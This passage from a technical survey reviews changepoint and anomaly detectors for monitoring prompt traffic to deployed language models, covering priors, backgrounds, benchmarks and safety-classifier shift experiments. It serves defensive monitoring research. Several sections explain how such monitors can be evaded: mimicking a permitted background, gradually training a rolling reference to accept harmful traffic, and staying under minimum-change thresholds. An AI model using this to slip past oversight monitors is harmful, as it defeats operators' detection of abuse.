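The obvious remedy is to estimate the hazard as prompts arrive. Wilson, Nassar and Gold published a method for this in 2010. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) describes the simplest case, in which the hazard is an unknown constant with a beta prior. The prior's parameter a acts as a count of the times the stream has changed, and b as a count of the times it has not, so the estimated hazard is a / (a + b).

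The detector never observes changes directly, so it can't simply count them. It instead keeps a separate hypothesis for every combination of run length r and change count a, and it updates each one with its own hazard. In the notation of the run-length recursion:

- Growth branch: J′(r + 1, a) = J(r, a) × π(r) × b / (a + b)
- Changepoint branch: J′(0, a + 1) = Σ J(r, a) × π(r) × a / (a + b), summed over all r

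The number of prompts so far determines b once a is known. After 1,000 prompts there are about half a million combinations, compared with about 1,000 run lengths in the plain recursion. *Evidence accumulation and change rate inference* (2016) gives a method that needs less computation for streams that switch between a few known states, such as "mostly chat" and "mostly coding". The method tracks only the current state and the number of changes. A further approximation replaces the full distribution of that number with a few summary statistics, and it can still find the most likely change rate when the measurements aren't too noisy.

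When changes are rare, a detector takes a long time to learn how often they happen, because only the changes themselves carry much information about their rate. Suppose traffic changed three times last year and the operator knows exactly when. Starting from a flat prior, the 95% interval for the yearly rate runs from about 1.1 to 8.8. Estimating the rate to within about 20% would require roughly 100 changes, which would take 33 years at three per year, and the rate probably wouldn't stay constant that long. Heavier traffic doesn't help, because it makes changes easier to see but not more frequent.

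Tuning the hazard on past data runs into the same shortage. *Bayesian Autoregressive Online Change-Point Detection with Time-Varying Parameters* (2024) sets the hazard using a small sample of the series. If traffic changes every few months, a sample of several weeks may contain no changes.

Regular changes in normal traffic can also distort the estimated hazard, which is the probability of a changepoint at each time step. If the share of coding requests rises every morning and falls every evening, a detector that assumes a constant mix may record two changes a day. With hourly data, its estimated hazard would approach 1/12, and it would then report the next change on very little evidence.

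### What detectors without a prior avoid

CUSUM, Shiryaev-Roberts and e-detectors don't use a hazard, so their false-alarm guarantees don't depend on getting the change rate right. An average run length of 1,000 hours stays the same whether real changes come every week or every decade.

A guarantee on the average run length limits how often false alarms occur, but the operator still needs the change rate to judge how likely an alarm is to be real. If real changes are 10,000 hours apart on average, a detector with an average run length of 1,000 hours between false alarms will raise roughly ten false alarms for every true one.

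These detectors also depend on the background just as much as Bayesian ones do.

### When the normal flag rate moves

The two-state anomaly filter described earlier assumes that a classifier flags 2% of normal prompts. Two flagged prompts in a row raise the filter's probability of an anomaly from its resting level to 85%. If prompts in normal traffic are independent, such a pair occurs at about one position in 2,500 (0.02 × 0.02).

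Now suppose the classifier flags 1% of ordinary chats and 21% of questions about computer security. If security questions make up 5% of prompts, the overall flag rate is 2%. Then several universities start a security course, and the share of security questions rises to 45%. The flag rate rises to 10% although nobody is doing anything wrong, and flagged pairs now occur at one position in 100. At 45 prompts a second, that is about one pair every two seconds instead of one a minute.

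With the correct background rate of 10%, each flagged prompt would multiply the odds of an anomaly by 5 instead of 25, and the probability would rise above 80% only after four flagged prompts in a row. Four in a row occur at one position in 10,000.

If the normal flag rate rose further, the false alarms would merge. Under the outdated 2% background rate, each flagged prompt adds 3.22 to the log odds of an anomaly and each unflagged prompt subtracts 0.67, so the two balance when about 17% of prompts are flagged. Above that rate, normal traffic raises the log odds on average, and the filter would report an anomaly most of the time.

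Network security has the same difficulty because internet traffic is also non-stationary. Perusquía, Griffin and Villa (2020) review changepoint methods for this traffic in *Bayesian Models Applied to Cyber Security Anomaly Detection Problems*. They report the argument that traffic is poorly understood both before and after an attack, so neither distribution in the likelihood ratio is known.

### Why some restriction is unavoidable

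One response is to count more kinds of background as normal. An operator who has seen the effect of a security course might decide that a rise from 2% to 10% over a week is acceptable. But suppose a group of attackers then produces exactly the same rise, and the flag rate is all that the detector measures. No detector can do better on the attack than its false-alarm limit allows:

1. The operator lists the permitted backgrounds. Each is a complete description of how the monitoring statistic may behave over time, and one of them is the path from 2% to 10%.
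2. The detector must have a false-alarm probability of at most 5% under every permitted background.
3. The attack gives the monitoring statistic the same distribution as the permitted path, so an alarm is equally likely in both cases.
4. The detector therefore raises an alarm for the attack at most 5% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to the average run length. If it must be at least one million prompts under every permitted background, it will also be at least one million under the attack.

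More computing power or a better algorithm can't solve this problem. Bélanger's definition of a transient requires it to be statistically distinct from the background, because otherwise it couldn't be detected. A Bayesian detector will still produce a probability, but the likelihood ratio between the attack and the permitted background is 1, so that probability depends entirely on how common the operator believed each to be beforehand.

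Detection therefore needs a restriction on how normal traffic may move. The simplest is a ceiling. Suppose the normal flag rate may vary in any way from prompt to prompt, as long as it never exceeds a set limit. An e-detector can handle this by betting against the limit, but the price is a longer delay. For a harmful change that raises the flag rate to 10%, with an average run length of at least one million prompts, the first-order formula log γ / I gives:

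| Highest flag rate permitted as normal | Evidence per prompt (I) | Approximate delay in prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.084 | 160 |
| 5% | 0.021 | 670 |
| 9% | 0.0006 | 23,000 |
| 10% | 0 | No reliable detection |

On a busy system, even 23,000 prompts arrive in less than nine minutes. If the prompts are independent, heavy traffic can make up for a high ceiling on the normal flag rate, provided the harmful change pushes the rate above it. A ceiling doesn't help detect harm that leaves the flag rate low. Other restrictions use more of what an operator knows about normal traffic.

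### Daily and weekly cycles

Much of the variation in normal traffic may be regular. In the example from the first section, coding makes up 25% of prompts on weekdays, and a detector set to a base rate of 10% quickly reports a change. A detector set to 25% on weekdays and 10% at weekends avoids this false alarm.

*A Bayesian Theory of Change Detection in Statistically Periodic Random Processes* (Banerjee, Gurram and Whipps, 2019) extends Shiryaev's theory to independent observations whose distribution repeats after a fixed period, such as a day or a week. The posterior probability of a change follows the same two steps as before, except that the likelihood ratio for each observation uses the pre-change and post-change distributions for that point in the cycle.

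The best alarm threshold also varies over the cycle. For example, if the next hour is usually far more informative than the current one, it may be worth waiting before raising an alarm. But Banerjee and colleagues prove that when false alarms must be very rare, a single fixed threshold comes close to the shortest possible detection delay.

Modeling traffic as a cycle gives the operator more to learn. A weekly cycle with a separate mix for every hour has 168 mixes, and a month of data contains only about four examples of each. In *Cyclostationary Statistical Models and Algorithms for Anomaly Detection Using Multi-Modal Data*, Banerjee, Whipps and colleagues (2018) leave less to estimate by dividing the cycle into a few blocks and treating the background as constant within each. They tested this on counts of people, vehicles and Instagram posts in New York on four Sundays, one of which had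 a 5K run. They divided each day into four blocks and estimated the normal averages from a single Sunday without a run.

Some changes affect only one block of the cycle, such as the hour from seven to eight each morning. For these changes, the 2018 paper uses a separate detector for each block. Its bound on the detection delay is inversely proportional to the block's share of the data, so a detector that uses only one hour of data a day may take 24 times as long as one that uses the whole day.

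A periodic background fails when a school holiday or exam week interrupts the usual pattern, or when the pattern itself changes because the model gains users in another time zone. It can also fail if the reference week included a burst of abuse every night, because the detector would treat the same burst in later weeks as normal.

### Backgrounds that wander

Other movements in normal traffic have no schedule. In *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020) let the normal level take a small random step at every observation and look for jumps too large to be such steps. Their method finds the level at each time by minimizing a total penalty. A step of size d adds d² / s² to the penalty, where s is the standard deviation of the normal steps, and a changepoint adds a fixed amount β. Treating a jump of size d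 as a changepoint therefore gives a smaller penalty once d² exceeds β × s².

Allowing the level to wander between changes prevents many false changepoints. On about 4,000 measurements from a drilled well, a standard method that assumes a constant level between changes reported far too many changepoints, while a model with a wandering level gave a more plausible division into rock layers.

Allowing the level to wander also limits how much a detector can learn about a jump. If the level is constant apart from the jump, every extra observation on either side improves the estimate of the jump's size. If the level wanders, observations far from the jump are little help in estimating the level just before or after it. Romano and colleagues show that the information about a jump stays bounded however long the stretches on either side are.

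The amount of useful data can be surprisingly small. Suppose the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the level moves by a typical step of 0.1 per observation. Endless data on both sides of the change would then give an estimate of the jump only about as precise as ten observations on each side would give with a constant level. (For small steps, this equivalent number of observations is roughly the noise's standard deviation divided by the typical step size.) The standard error of the estimated jump is about 0.45, so a jump of 0.5 may never be clearly detectable. With a stable background, however, a detector eventually finds any lasting shift, no matter how small.

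Bélanger also points out that, for short events against a variable background, it matters how long the event lasts compared with the time over which the background varies. A two-hour burst is easy to separate from a seasonal trend but hard to separate from a background that often rises and falls within two hours.

Even if normal traffic moves in random steps, some kinds of slow change are still unlikely. Suppose coding's share of traffic normally moves up or down by about half a percentage point a week, and then starts rising by half a point every week. No single step looks unusual. But random steps partly cancel, so after nine weeks their total has a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, while the steady rise has reached 4.5. A test on the accumulated movement could find a trend that a test for jumps misses. This advantage disappears if normal traffic also has long trends, as it would while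 a product is growing.

The step size must also be estimated from data. If it is too large, the model fits real changes as wandering, and if it is too small, it fits ordinary movement as a series of changes. The method of Romano and colleagues analyzes a complete series after the fact. For live monitoring, the older forecasting models of Harrison and Stevens, described above, also allow a wandering level but update it with each observation.

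### A reference that moves with the traffic

Many operators would choose a simpler solution and compare this week's traffic with that of the last few weeks instead of with a fixed reference sample. Xie notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate for systems that learn, drift or face inputs that adapt to them. Comparing against a rolling reference requires no model of how traffic changes, and it does not flag gradual change that is slow relative to the length of the window.

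It misses slow increases in harmful traffic for the same reason. Suppose coding's share of traffic rises by half a percentage point a week, the reference is the average of the previous four weeks, and an alarm requires a difference of two points. The current week is always 1.25 points above the reference, so the alarm never goes off, even after coding has gone from 10% to 40%. The same would happen with requests for malware. Axelsson lists this among the known weaknesses of self-learning detectors, because an attacker can gradually teach them that illegitimate activity is normal.

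Abrupt changes also become harder to detect as the reference fills with data from after the change. If coding jumps overnight from 10% to 40% of traffic and stays there, the difference from the four-week reference is 30 points in the first week, 22.5 in the second, 15 in the third, 7.5 in the fourth and zero from then on. After a month the monitor shows nothing unusual, even if nobody has responded to the alarm.

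Bélanger recommends running several procedures in parallel, each with its own timescale. In the example of the slow rise, the difference from a 26-week reference would exceed the two-point threshold in the fifth week. An operator could also keep the launch sample or the evaluation prompts as a permanent second reference. Comparing traffic with this reference catches any slow shift that affects the monitoring statistic, including harmless ones, so somebody has to judge whether the accumulated difference matters.

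### Monitoring each topic or customer separately

In the security course example, the classifier flagged 1% of ordinary chats and 21% of security questions both before and after the change, so a separate detector for each topic would not have raised an alarm. Perusquía and colleagues describe the same approach for computer networks, where an analyst can split traffic by source or destination and monitor each part.

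This restriction lets topic shares vary freely but requires the distribution within each topic to stay the same. It works well when the topics are homogeneous and the harmful change occurs within one of them, such as when the flag rate among security questions rises from 21% to 35%.

However, each detector gets less data. A topic with 5% of the traffic takes 20 times as many prompts overall to supply the same number of observations. More detectors also create more chances of a false alarm. With 50 detectors, keeping the same overall guarantee may require a threshold 50 times as high, which adds about 3.9 to the log-likelihood needed for each one to raise an alarm. Dividing traffic by customer makes both problems worse, and a new customer has no record of normal behavior.

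Separate detectors for each category also miss shifts in the mix of categories, which are among the changes that matter most here. When traffic moved from 90% chat and 10% coding to 60% chat and 40% coding, the model's failure rate nearly tripled, but separate detectors would have reported no change because nothing changed within either category. An operator who uses them also has to track each category's share of traffic, and can recalculate the expected failure rate from those shares without deciding whether the shift was "normal".

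### Weighted conformal martingales

Another approach is to declare which shifts are acceptable and test for everything else. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, do this by modifying an existing betting method called a *conformal test martingale*. The standard version works as follows:

1. Give each example in a calibration sample a score for how strange it is, such as the size of the model's error.
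2. When a new example arrives, calculate its *p-value*, the share of scores, including its own, that are larger than its score. Break ties at random.
3. Bet on the p-value. A bettor who expects small values might multiply the account by 1.5 − p.
4. Raise an alarm when the account reaches c times its starting value.

If the examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of 1.5 − p is then 1, so the bet is fair. The probability that the account *ever* reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. Like an e-detector, the method needs no prior on change times.

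Exchangeability fails whenever the traffic mix changes. Suppose coding rises from 10% to 40% of prompts and every coding error is larger than every chat error. The bettor then gains 15% per prompt on average, even though the model handles both kinds of prompt as well as before.

Prinster and colleagues correct for this by weighting each calibration score by the ratio of how common such inputs are now to how common they were. In this case coding examples get a weight of 4 and chats a weight of 2/3. Suppose the calibration sample has 90 chats and 10 coding tasks, and a new coding task has a larger error than all the chats and half of the coding tasks. Its ordinary p-value is about 5%, which looks suspicious. Its weighted p-value is about 21%, because such errors are no longer rare in the new mix.

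An alarm now means either that the relationship between inputs and right answers has changed or that the inputs have shifted in a way the weights don't capture. To tell these apart, WATCH runs a second, unweighted martingale on the inputs alone. If both martingales raise an alarm, the likely cause is an extreme shift in inputs, but if only the main one does, the relationship between inputs and right answers has probably changed. WATCH also uses the second martingale to decide when to start adapting, and then estimates the weights with a classifier that learns to distinguish old inputs from new ones.

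The guarantee holds only if the weights are correct, and Prinster and colleagues leave the effect of approximate weights to future work. The general theorem also requires *bag sufficiency*, which means that each new example may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Earlier versions of the paper omitted this condition, and the current version includes a counterexample with three observations.

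A bigger obstacle for language models is that WATCH needs labels. It requires the right answer after each prediction, and most prompts to a deployed model never receive one. Without labels, the method could test only the inputs. Correct weights make any new mix of familiar inputs look normal, so only inputs unlike anything in the calibration sample could raise an alarm. The identifiability argument applies here too, because a monitor that treats every reweighting of the old inputs as normal can't detect a harmful one.

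### Prompts from the same user or session

These backgrounds all describe how the mix moves, but prompts also depend on one another when the mix is constant. Suppose 2% of prompts are flagged overall, but the prompt after a flagged one in the same session has a 50% chance of being flagged. If the detector reads sessions one at a time, flagged pairs occur at about one position in 100, instead of the one in 2,500 expected if prompts were independent. This is the same increase as in the security course example, but the flag rate hasn't changed.

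On a busy system, prompts from thousands of people are interleaved, so two neighboring prompts rarely come from the same person. Hourly counts still contain whole sessions, though. If every session has m prompts and the correlation between any two of its flags is c, the variance of the count is

1 + (m − 1) × c

times what it would be for independent prompts. With ten prompts per session and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5. Among 1,000 prompts at a flag rate of 2%, a count of 35 is 3.4 standard deviations above the average if prompts are independent, but only 1.4 if they come in such sessions.

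One solution is to model the dependence between observations. *Bayesian Autoregressive Online Change-Point Detection with Time-Varying Parameters* extends the run-length recursion to streams in which each observation depends on earlier ones. Romano and colleagues instead assume that a fraction of the noise at each step carries over to the next. If half carries over, the average of a long stretch has three times the variance it would have with independent noise of the same size.

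Romano and colleagues warn, however, that a level with large random steps produces data much like those from a constant level with strongly dependent noise. Confusing the two had little effect on their estimates of when changes occurred, but it affected their estimates of the level more. An operator might therefore know that traffic jumped on Tuesday without knowing how far the normal mix had moved by then.

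The conformal methods don't avoid the problem. Xie points out that multi-turn conversations, retrieved documents and tools all create histories for which exchangeability is hard to justify. Bag sufficiency is a weaker assumption, but an ordinary session violates it too, because the next prompt usually depends on which prompt came last, not just on the collection of earlier prompts.

It is simpler to treat each session as one observation, for example, by recording whether it contains any flagged prompt. Axelsson similarly groups log entries into events, estimating that an average intrusion affects ten entries. Grouping removes dependence within a session, but not between sessions by the same user or between requests generated from the same template. It also reduces a single user's burst of 200 dangerous requests to one flagged session, so an operator who cares about such bursts would need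 a separate detector that counts prompts per user.

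## Results on simulated data and labelled benchmarks

In a simulation, the experimenter decides when each change happens and so knows which alarms are right. Labelled benchmarks approximate this with real data in which people have marked the changes by eye. For both, researchers usually report *precision*, the share of reported changes that are real, and *recall*, the share of real changes that the detector reports. The *F1 score* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

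### A simulation with anomalies and changepoints

*Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series* tests Chen and Wu's model of anomalies and changepoints on 1,000 simulated series of 1,000 observations each. Each series has six changepoints, at which the mean jumps to a different value among 2, 4, 6 and 8. Every 100 observations, there is also an anomaly that lasts one or four observations and moves the mean up or down by 2 or 4. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so even the smallest shift is four standard deviations.

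| Method | Changepoint precision | Changepoint recall | Anomaly F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain run-length recursion | 0.289 | 0.973 | – |
| BARD | 0.538 | 0.707 | 0.370 |
| CAPA | 0.501 | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| JEPO | 0.848 | 0.877 | 0.638 |
| Chen and Wu, full version | 0.942 | 0.968 | 0.899 |
| Chen and Wu, faster version | 0.928 | 0.971 | 0.902 |

CAPA, which detects single outliers and longer anomalies, was the best of the older methods for anomalies. JEPO, which estimates outliers and the model's parameters together, was the best of them for changepoints.

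The plain recursion found almost every changepoint, but judging by its precision, it reported about 20 per series, 14 of them false. It mistook 69% of the anomalies for changepoints, and one burst can count twice, as in the riddle example. The full version, which includes the anomaly hypothesis, reported about six changepoints per series, with roughly one false report in every three series. Recall barely changed, so the gain came almost entirely from better classification. BARD probably did poorly on anomalies because it assumes a permanent baseline, while the baseline in these series changes six times.

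The test conditions favored the new method. Chen and Wu set the maximum anomaly length to its true value of four and used the true value of 0.25 in their prior for the noise variance. The data followed the assumed normal distribution, and the mean was exactly constant between changes.

The constant mean is the most important of these for monitoring prompts. T-Tech's 116 million requests a month amount to about 160,000 an hour. If requests are independent, the hourly share of a topic that makes up 10% of traffic has a sampling standard deviation of less than 0.1 percentage points. An ordinary fluctuation of 0.3 points would therefore stand out as much as the smallest changes in the simulation. On a busy system, most of the variation in hourly counts comes from changes in the background, which the simulation holds constant.

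The sensitivity analysis covers some of the other choices. Accuracy fell markedly when the maximum anomaly length was below four and stayed stable from four to eight, so it is safer to set it too high than too low, at least up to twice the true value. The best results came with a prior change probability of 0.1 and an ending probability between 0.2 and 0.3, both higher than the true frequencies. A higher change probability also shortened the delay. (The method waits for at least five observations before it reports a changepoint. Its average delays, which are below one observation, can't include that wait.)

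In a separate test with fainter anomalies, the new method's recall was 8.5% to 28.6% higher than the plain recursion's. The anomaly hypothesis can therefore help find weak bursts as well as classify strong ones.

### Searches about stock prices

Chen and Wu also applied the faster version to real data, the hourly volume of US searches about stock prices from January 2023 to August 2024. They gave each hour of the day its own level and excluded Fridays and weekends, whose daily patterns differ, leaving 7,945 observations.

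Most of the detected anomalies were public holidays, when the markets are closed. The changepoints included the US banking crisis of 2023 and the switches to and from daylight saving time. When prompts are monitored by the hour, a clock change can likewise register as a lasting change, because it shifts the daily cycle even though people's interests are the same.

Detecting an anomaly took 92 hours on average, although the longest permitted anomaly was 32 hours, so a typical alarm came well after the holiday had ended. A likely reason is that every new segment has to learn a separate level for each hour of the day, which takes several days of data. The anomaly hypothesis was not the main cause, because the plain recursion took 88 hours. An alarm this late can still help to clean a reference sample, but it is too late to help respond to an attack.

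The paper's supplement also applies the method to electric load. The evidence of accuracy on the search data is that the reported changes coincide with known events. *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (van den Burg and Williams, 2020) criticizes this kind of argument as neither fair nor accurate. In nineteen months of financial news, one can find an event near almost any date.

### Benchmarks labelled by people

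van den Burg and Williams built a benchmark to replace such arguments. They collected 37 real series, such as oil prices and the flow of the Nile, and had five data scientists mark the abrupt changes in each. The annotators saw no dates, values or titles, so they couldn't rely on their knowledge of history. A reported change counted as correct if it fell within five observations of one that any annotator had marked.

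They ran each method twice, once with its default settings and once with the settings that gave the best score on each series. These are some of the F1 scores for series with a single variable:

| Method | Default settings | Best settings for each series |
|---|---|---|
| Run-length recursion | 0.662 | 0.886 |
| Binary segmentation | 0.698 | 0.873 |
| Robust recursion of Knoblauch and colleagues | 0.397 | 0.677 |
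| Never report a change | 0.645 | 0.645 |

Binary segmentation finds the best place to split a series in two, then repeats the search within each part. The last row scores so well because many of the series have few changes and every method is credited with finding a change at the start of each series.

With the best settings, the Bayesian method ranked first, although its lead over binary segmentation and several others was not statistically significant. With default settings, neither it nor any other method was significantly better than never reporting a change. The robust version did worse than the plain one with both settings. Part of the gap with default settings arose because the robust version failed to run on two series and scored zero on them, but that doesn't explain the gap with the best settings. Its protection against outliers evidently helped little on these data.

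The second column is an upper limit, since choosing the best settings requires the labels. Van den Burg and Williams stress that an analyst with unlabelled data couldn't choose settings this way. An operator who monitors prompts has the same problem, and usually has few or no confirmed changes from which to learn the hazard and the priors.

Later benchmarks give similar results. *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (Costa, Tucci and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve methods on speed measurements from three large software systems, which 14 experts had labelled. Binary segmentation was the best overall. The Bayesian method was average with its default settings, but about as good as binary segmentation when given the best settings for each series. On data from the database SAP HANA, tuning raised the Bayesian method's precision from 62% to 97%,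 because the default version had treated noise as change.

Costa and colleagues also looked for features of a series that predict how well the methods do on it, and found that length mattered most by far. They suggest that a longer series has more points where a false alarm can occur and more time for slow trends to develop, both of which would be worse in an unending stream of prompts.

The largest of these benchmarks, *TSB-SEG* (Chavelli, Yang and colleagues, 2026), has 592 series and 26 algorithms. No method was best everywhere, and tuning for each dataset was decisive. The main ranking excludes the Bayesian method because the computation it needs grows at least with the square of the series' length. Neither it nor the other methods excluded for similar reasons beat the best of the main group on the series they could process. Pruning reduces the computation, as described earlier, but long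 series are still a practical problem because T-Tech receives about as many requests in twenty minutes as there are observations in the main benchmark's longest series (about 56,000).

People's labels are uncertain too, so a detector that disagrees with one annotator may well agree with another. At Mozilla, eleven performance engineers marked changes in 174 series of speed measurements. *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22% of the 5,781 marks had no support from any other annotator of the same series, and only 24% had support from all of them.

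The same study reports that Mozilla's existing system produced 3,912 groups of alerts over a year. Engineers judged 12.5% of them false and had not yet reached a decision on another 31%. One false alert took about four working days to investigate. Among the alternatives Besbes and colleagues tested, methods that analyze a whole series at once found more of the marked changes but raised more false alarms. Requiring several methods to agree reduced this trade-off and improved the F1 score by 11%.

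These benchmarks mostly don't test monitoring. For instance, van den Burg and Williams scored the Bayesian method on its most probable division of the complete series, so it could use later data to correct an early mistake. Their scores don't include the detection delay or the time between false alarms, which an operator has to trade off against each other.

### The same records in two orders

Researchers often have no suitable recording of a live stream, so they build a test stream by combining separate datasets. Youssef's audit of intrusion-detection tests shows how much this construction can affect the results.

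Youssef arranged 1.6 million records of network traffic from five days in 2017, 22% of them attacks, into two streams. One was in chronological order. The other took one record from each day in turn (Monday, Tuesday and so on). The last 15% of each stream, 240,000 records, was the test set. In the chronological stream, the test set came entirely from Friday, when attacks were frequent, and 68% of it was attacks. In the other stream, the test set also included records from earlier days, when attacks were less frequent, which lowered the share of attacks to 25%.

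Youssef then compared two detectors by average precision, which is high when attacks rank near the top. One detector derives from the run-length recursion, and the other, ECOD, scores each record by how extreme its values are. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of records that are attacks.

| Test set | Share of attacks | Bayesian-derived detector | ECOD |
|---|---|---|---|
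| Time order, all records | 68% | 0.728 | 0.755 |
| Days in turn, all records | 25% | 0.545 | 0.419 |
| Time order, shared records only | 78% | 0.906 | 0.844 |
| Days in turn, shared records only | 78% | 0.900 | 0.850 |

ECOD won in the first arrangement and the Bayesian-derived detector in the second. But the two test sets had only 78,000 records in common, and on those the Bayesian-derived detector won both times. Its score on them barely changed, although it had processed the earlier records in a different order. The reversal therefore seems to come from which records were in the test set. This assumes that the order of earlier records matters no more for the other test records than for the shared ones, which Youssef didn't test. The reversal appeared at three of seven starting points for the test set.

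The result is weak evidence for or against Bayesian changepoint detection itself. The detector's score was the larger of two numbers, one for how unusual a record was and one based on the weight of short run lengths. The first number alone ranked records better than the combination (0.832 against 0.728 in time order), and the second tended to rank attacks below normal traffic. A changepoint score should be high where an attack begins and low in the middle of a long one, so it is poorly suited to labelling individual records. This version also capped the run length at 500, which distorts the weights.

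Pooling several sources can create a mix of traffic that occurred in none of them. In a second dataset, attacks made up 15.8%, 3.5% and 0.2% of the test records in three recordings. Combining the recordings in equal parts gave 6.5%. The Bayesian-derived detector scored 0.943 on the combination but only 0.394 on the first recording, so the combined score would have badly misled an operator whose traffic resembled that recording.

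Someone who builds a test stream from public prompt collections also has to choose the order and proportions of the prompts. Suppose there are five collections, one of them made up of harmful requests. If the collections follow one another, the end of the stream contains only one kind of prompt. If they alternate, every stretch is one-fifth harmful. If a classifier flags 90% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, 82% of its flags would be correct in the alternating stream, but fewer than 2% would be correct in live traffic with one harmful prompt per thousand.

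Alternation also separates prompts that came from the same session, and Youssef warns that it can hide dependence over time. A detector that assumes independent prompts would then pass a test that it would fail on the original stream. Researchers could reveal such problems by publishing the share of prompts from each source, keeping the original timestamps and session labels, and repeating the test with another plausible arrangement. Youssef recommends nearly the same steps for network data.

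### Brief anomalies on a moving background

The background in Chen and Wu's simulation stays still between changes, while *focus and focus-cpt* (Romano, Ward and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a non-Bayesian detector on a moving background. At each observation, the detector compares the likelihood of the data under no change with their likelihood under the best-fitting single change at any earlier time. It stays fast on long streams because it discards possible change times that can no longer give the best fit.

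The simulated mean rises and falls smoothly between −0.8 and 0.8, with a full cycle every 400 observations. The simulation adds random noise and two brief anomalies, at observations 100 and 800, to this wave. By design, the detector ignores the wave and treats the normal mean as zero.

Without further restrictions, the test statistic responds to the wave as well as to the anomalies. To prevent this, the detector can use a minimum change size, keeping a possible starting time only if the average shift since then is at least that large. With a minimum above 0.8, the statistic no longer responds to the wave, and both anomalies stand out clearly.

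This works because the anomalies are larger than the background's normal movement and the experimenter knows the range of that movement. Suppose coding's share of prompts normally stays within eight percentage points of its average. A minimum change of ten points would prevent false alarms from this movement, but a rise of five points would go unreported even if it lasted for a year. If the normal range later widened to twelve points, the false alarms would return. Setting a minimum size therefore assumes a limit on how the background moves, as does the ceiling on the flag rate discussed in the previous section.

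The demonstration uses a single series, so it does not provide detection or false alarm rates. It also contains no lasting change. Chen and Wu's simulation includes lasting changes but no moving background. Live traffic is likely to have lasting changes, a moving background and short-lived anomalies, and neither simulation tests a detector on all three together.

### What simulation can show about live traffic

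A simulation can measure false-alarm rates that would take far too long to measure on real traffic. If a detector raises one false alarm a month, collecting ten takes most of a year, and real traffic would probably change in that time. A computer can generate thousands of years of traffic with no changepoints.

Romano and colleagues use simulations to set alarm thresholds. In one example, they simulate 500 series of 100,000 independent normal observations, record the highest value of the test statistic in each, and set the threshold at the level that only 1% of the series exceed. This threshold gives the intended false-alarm rate for data like those simulated. If real observations depend on one another or have occasional extreme values, the rate could be much higher, and the simulation would not show this.

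Resampling real data avoids inventing a distribution. For the Cleveland Cavaliers, the basketball team in the earlier e-detector example, the same paper sets the threshold by drawing at random from games before the test period. This preserves how often each score occurs but breaks up any winning or losing streaks. For prompts, drawing whole sessions would preserve the dependence within a session, and drawing whole weeks would also preserve daily and weekly cycles. But a few months of records contain only a dozen or so weeks, and none of them shows what normal traffic will look like after the next product launch.

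Simulations can also rule out methods. The plain recursion produced 14 false changepoints per series on clean data with large, abrupt shifts, and there is little reason to expect it to separate bursts from lasting changes any better in live traffic. Good results are weaker evidence about live traffic because, as van den Burg and Williams point out, a method has an unfair advantage when the simulated data behave as its model assumes. We can expect Chen and Wu's precision of 0.94 if traffic is constant between abrupt changes and anomalies last no longer than the operator allows for. Operators would need to check records of real traffic to see how often it meets those conditions.

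## Controlled experiments on streams of prompts and other text

In a controlled experiment on text, the experimenter decides when the text changes and what it changes to, as in a simulation, but most of the text is real, as in a record of live traffic. Researchers have run several such experiments on monitors for language models, but they used non-Bayesian detectors, so the results apply only indirectly to Bayesian methods.

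### Direct tests of Bayesian detectors

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have run a Bayesian changepoint detector on a stream of prompts to a language model. This is true both of detectors that use the run-length recursion and of those that compare a background model with an anomaly model. Companies may have run such experiments privately.

The closest work uses documents rather than prompts. *Merging Embedded Topics with Optimal Transport for Online Topic Modeling* (2025) proposes applying the topic-count approach described earlier to a stream of documents, by running Adams and MacKay's recursion on the shares of topics. *CHASM* notes that online changepoint detection for text has been studied relatively little and usually works on whole documents.

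*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) runs CUSUM over the tokens of a single user prompt to find attack strings that a program has added. This is a different task from detecting a change in the mix of prompts. *Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series* models anomalies and changepoints in numerical series, such as hourly search volumes. Xie argues for changepoint monitoring of deployed language models but reports no experiment.

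### Four safety classifiers and five constructed shifts

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports the largest experiment on prompts. It used four safety classifiers, which give each prompt a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. Two were small, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation (86 million parameters each), and two were large, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) and ShieldGemma (9 billion).

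Each run has four steps:

1. The classifier scores 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from a different collection.
2. The first 100 or 200 scores become the reference sample.
3. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with the reference sample, using the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic*. This is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of recent prompts score above 0.1, compared with 5% of reference prompts, the gap at that point is 0.35.
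4. The monitor raises an alarm when the gap exceeds a threshold, which Leong set using 50 streams without a shift.

Leong's 800 runs covered every combination of four classifiers, five collections, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. Leong paired each run with a control stream of 500 harmless prompts. A run counted as a detection only if the alarm came after the change and there was no alarm on the control stream.

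By this standard, the monitor detected the shift in 694 runs, or 86.8%. With a window of 100, the alarm came 39.7 prompts after the change on average. With a window of 200, it took 45.6. (Leong repeated all 800 runs in October 2026 after fixing an error in the detector's code, and the detection rate barely moved.)

All 800 shifted streams had an alarm at some point. The 106 failures were all due to false alarms. Of these runs, 68 had an alarm before the change and 45 had one on the control stream; seven had both. The share of control streams with an alarm ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa.

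Those rates are high for a busy system. At T-Tech's 45 requests a second, 500 prompts arrive in 11 seconds. A false alarm in 9.5% of such stretches would mean one about every two minutes, and a 2.0% rate would mean one about every nine minutes. The true rates may be slightly higher, because Leong's control prompts were among those used to set the threshold.

The delay depended on both the classifier and the shift. These are the average delays in prompts, over both window sizes:

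| Shift | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
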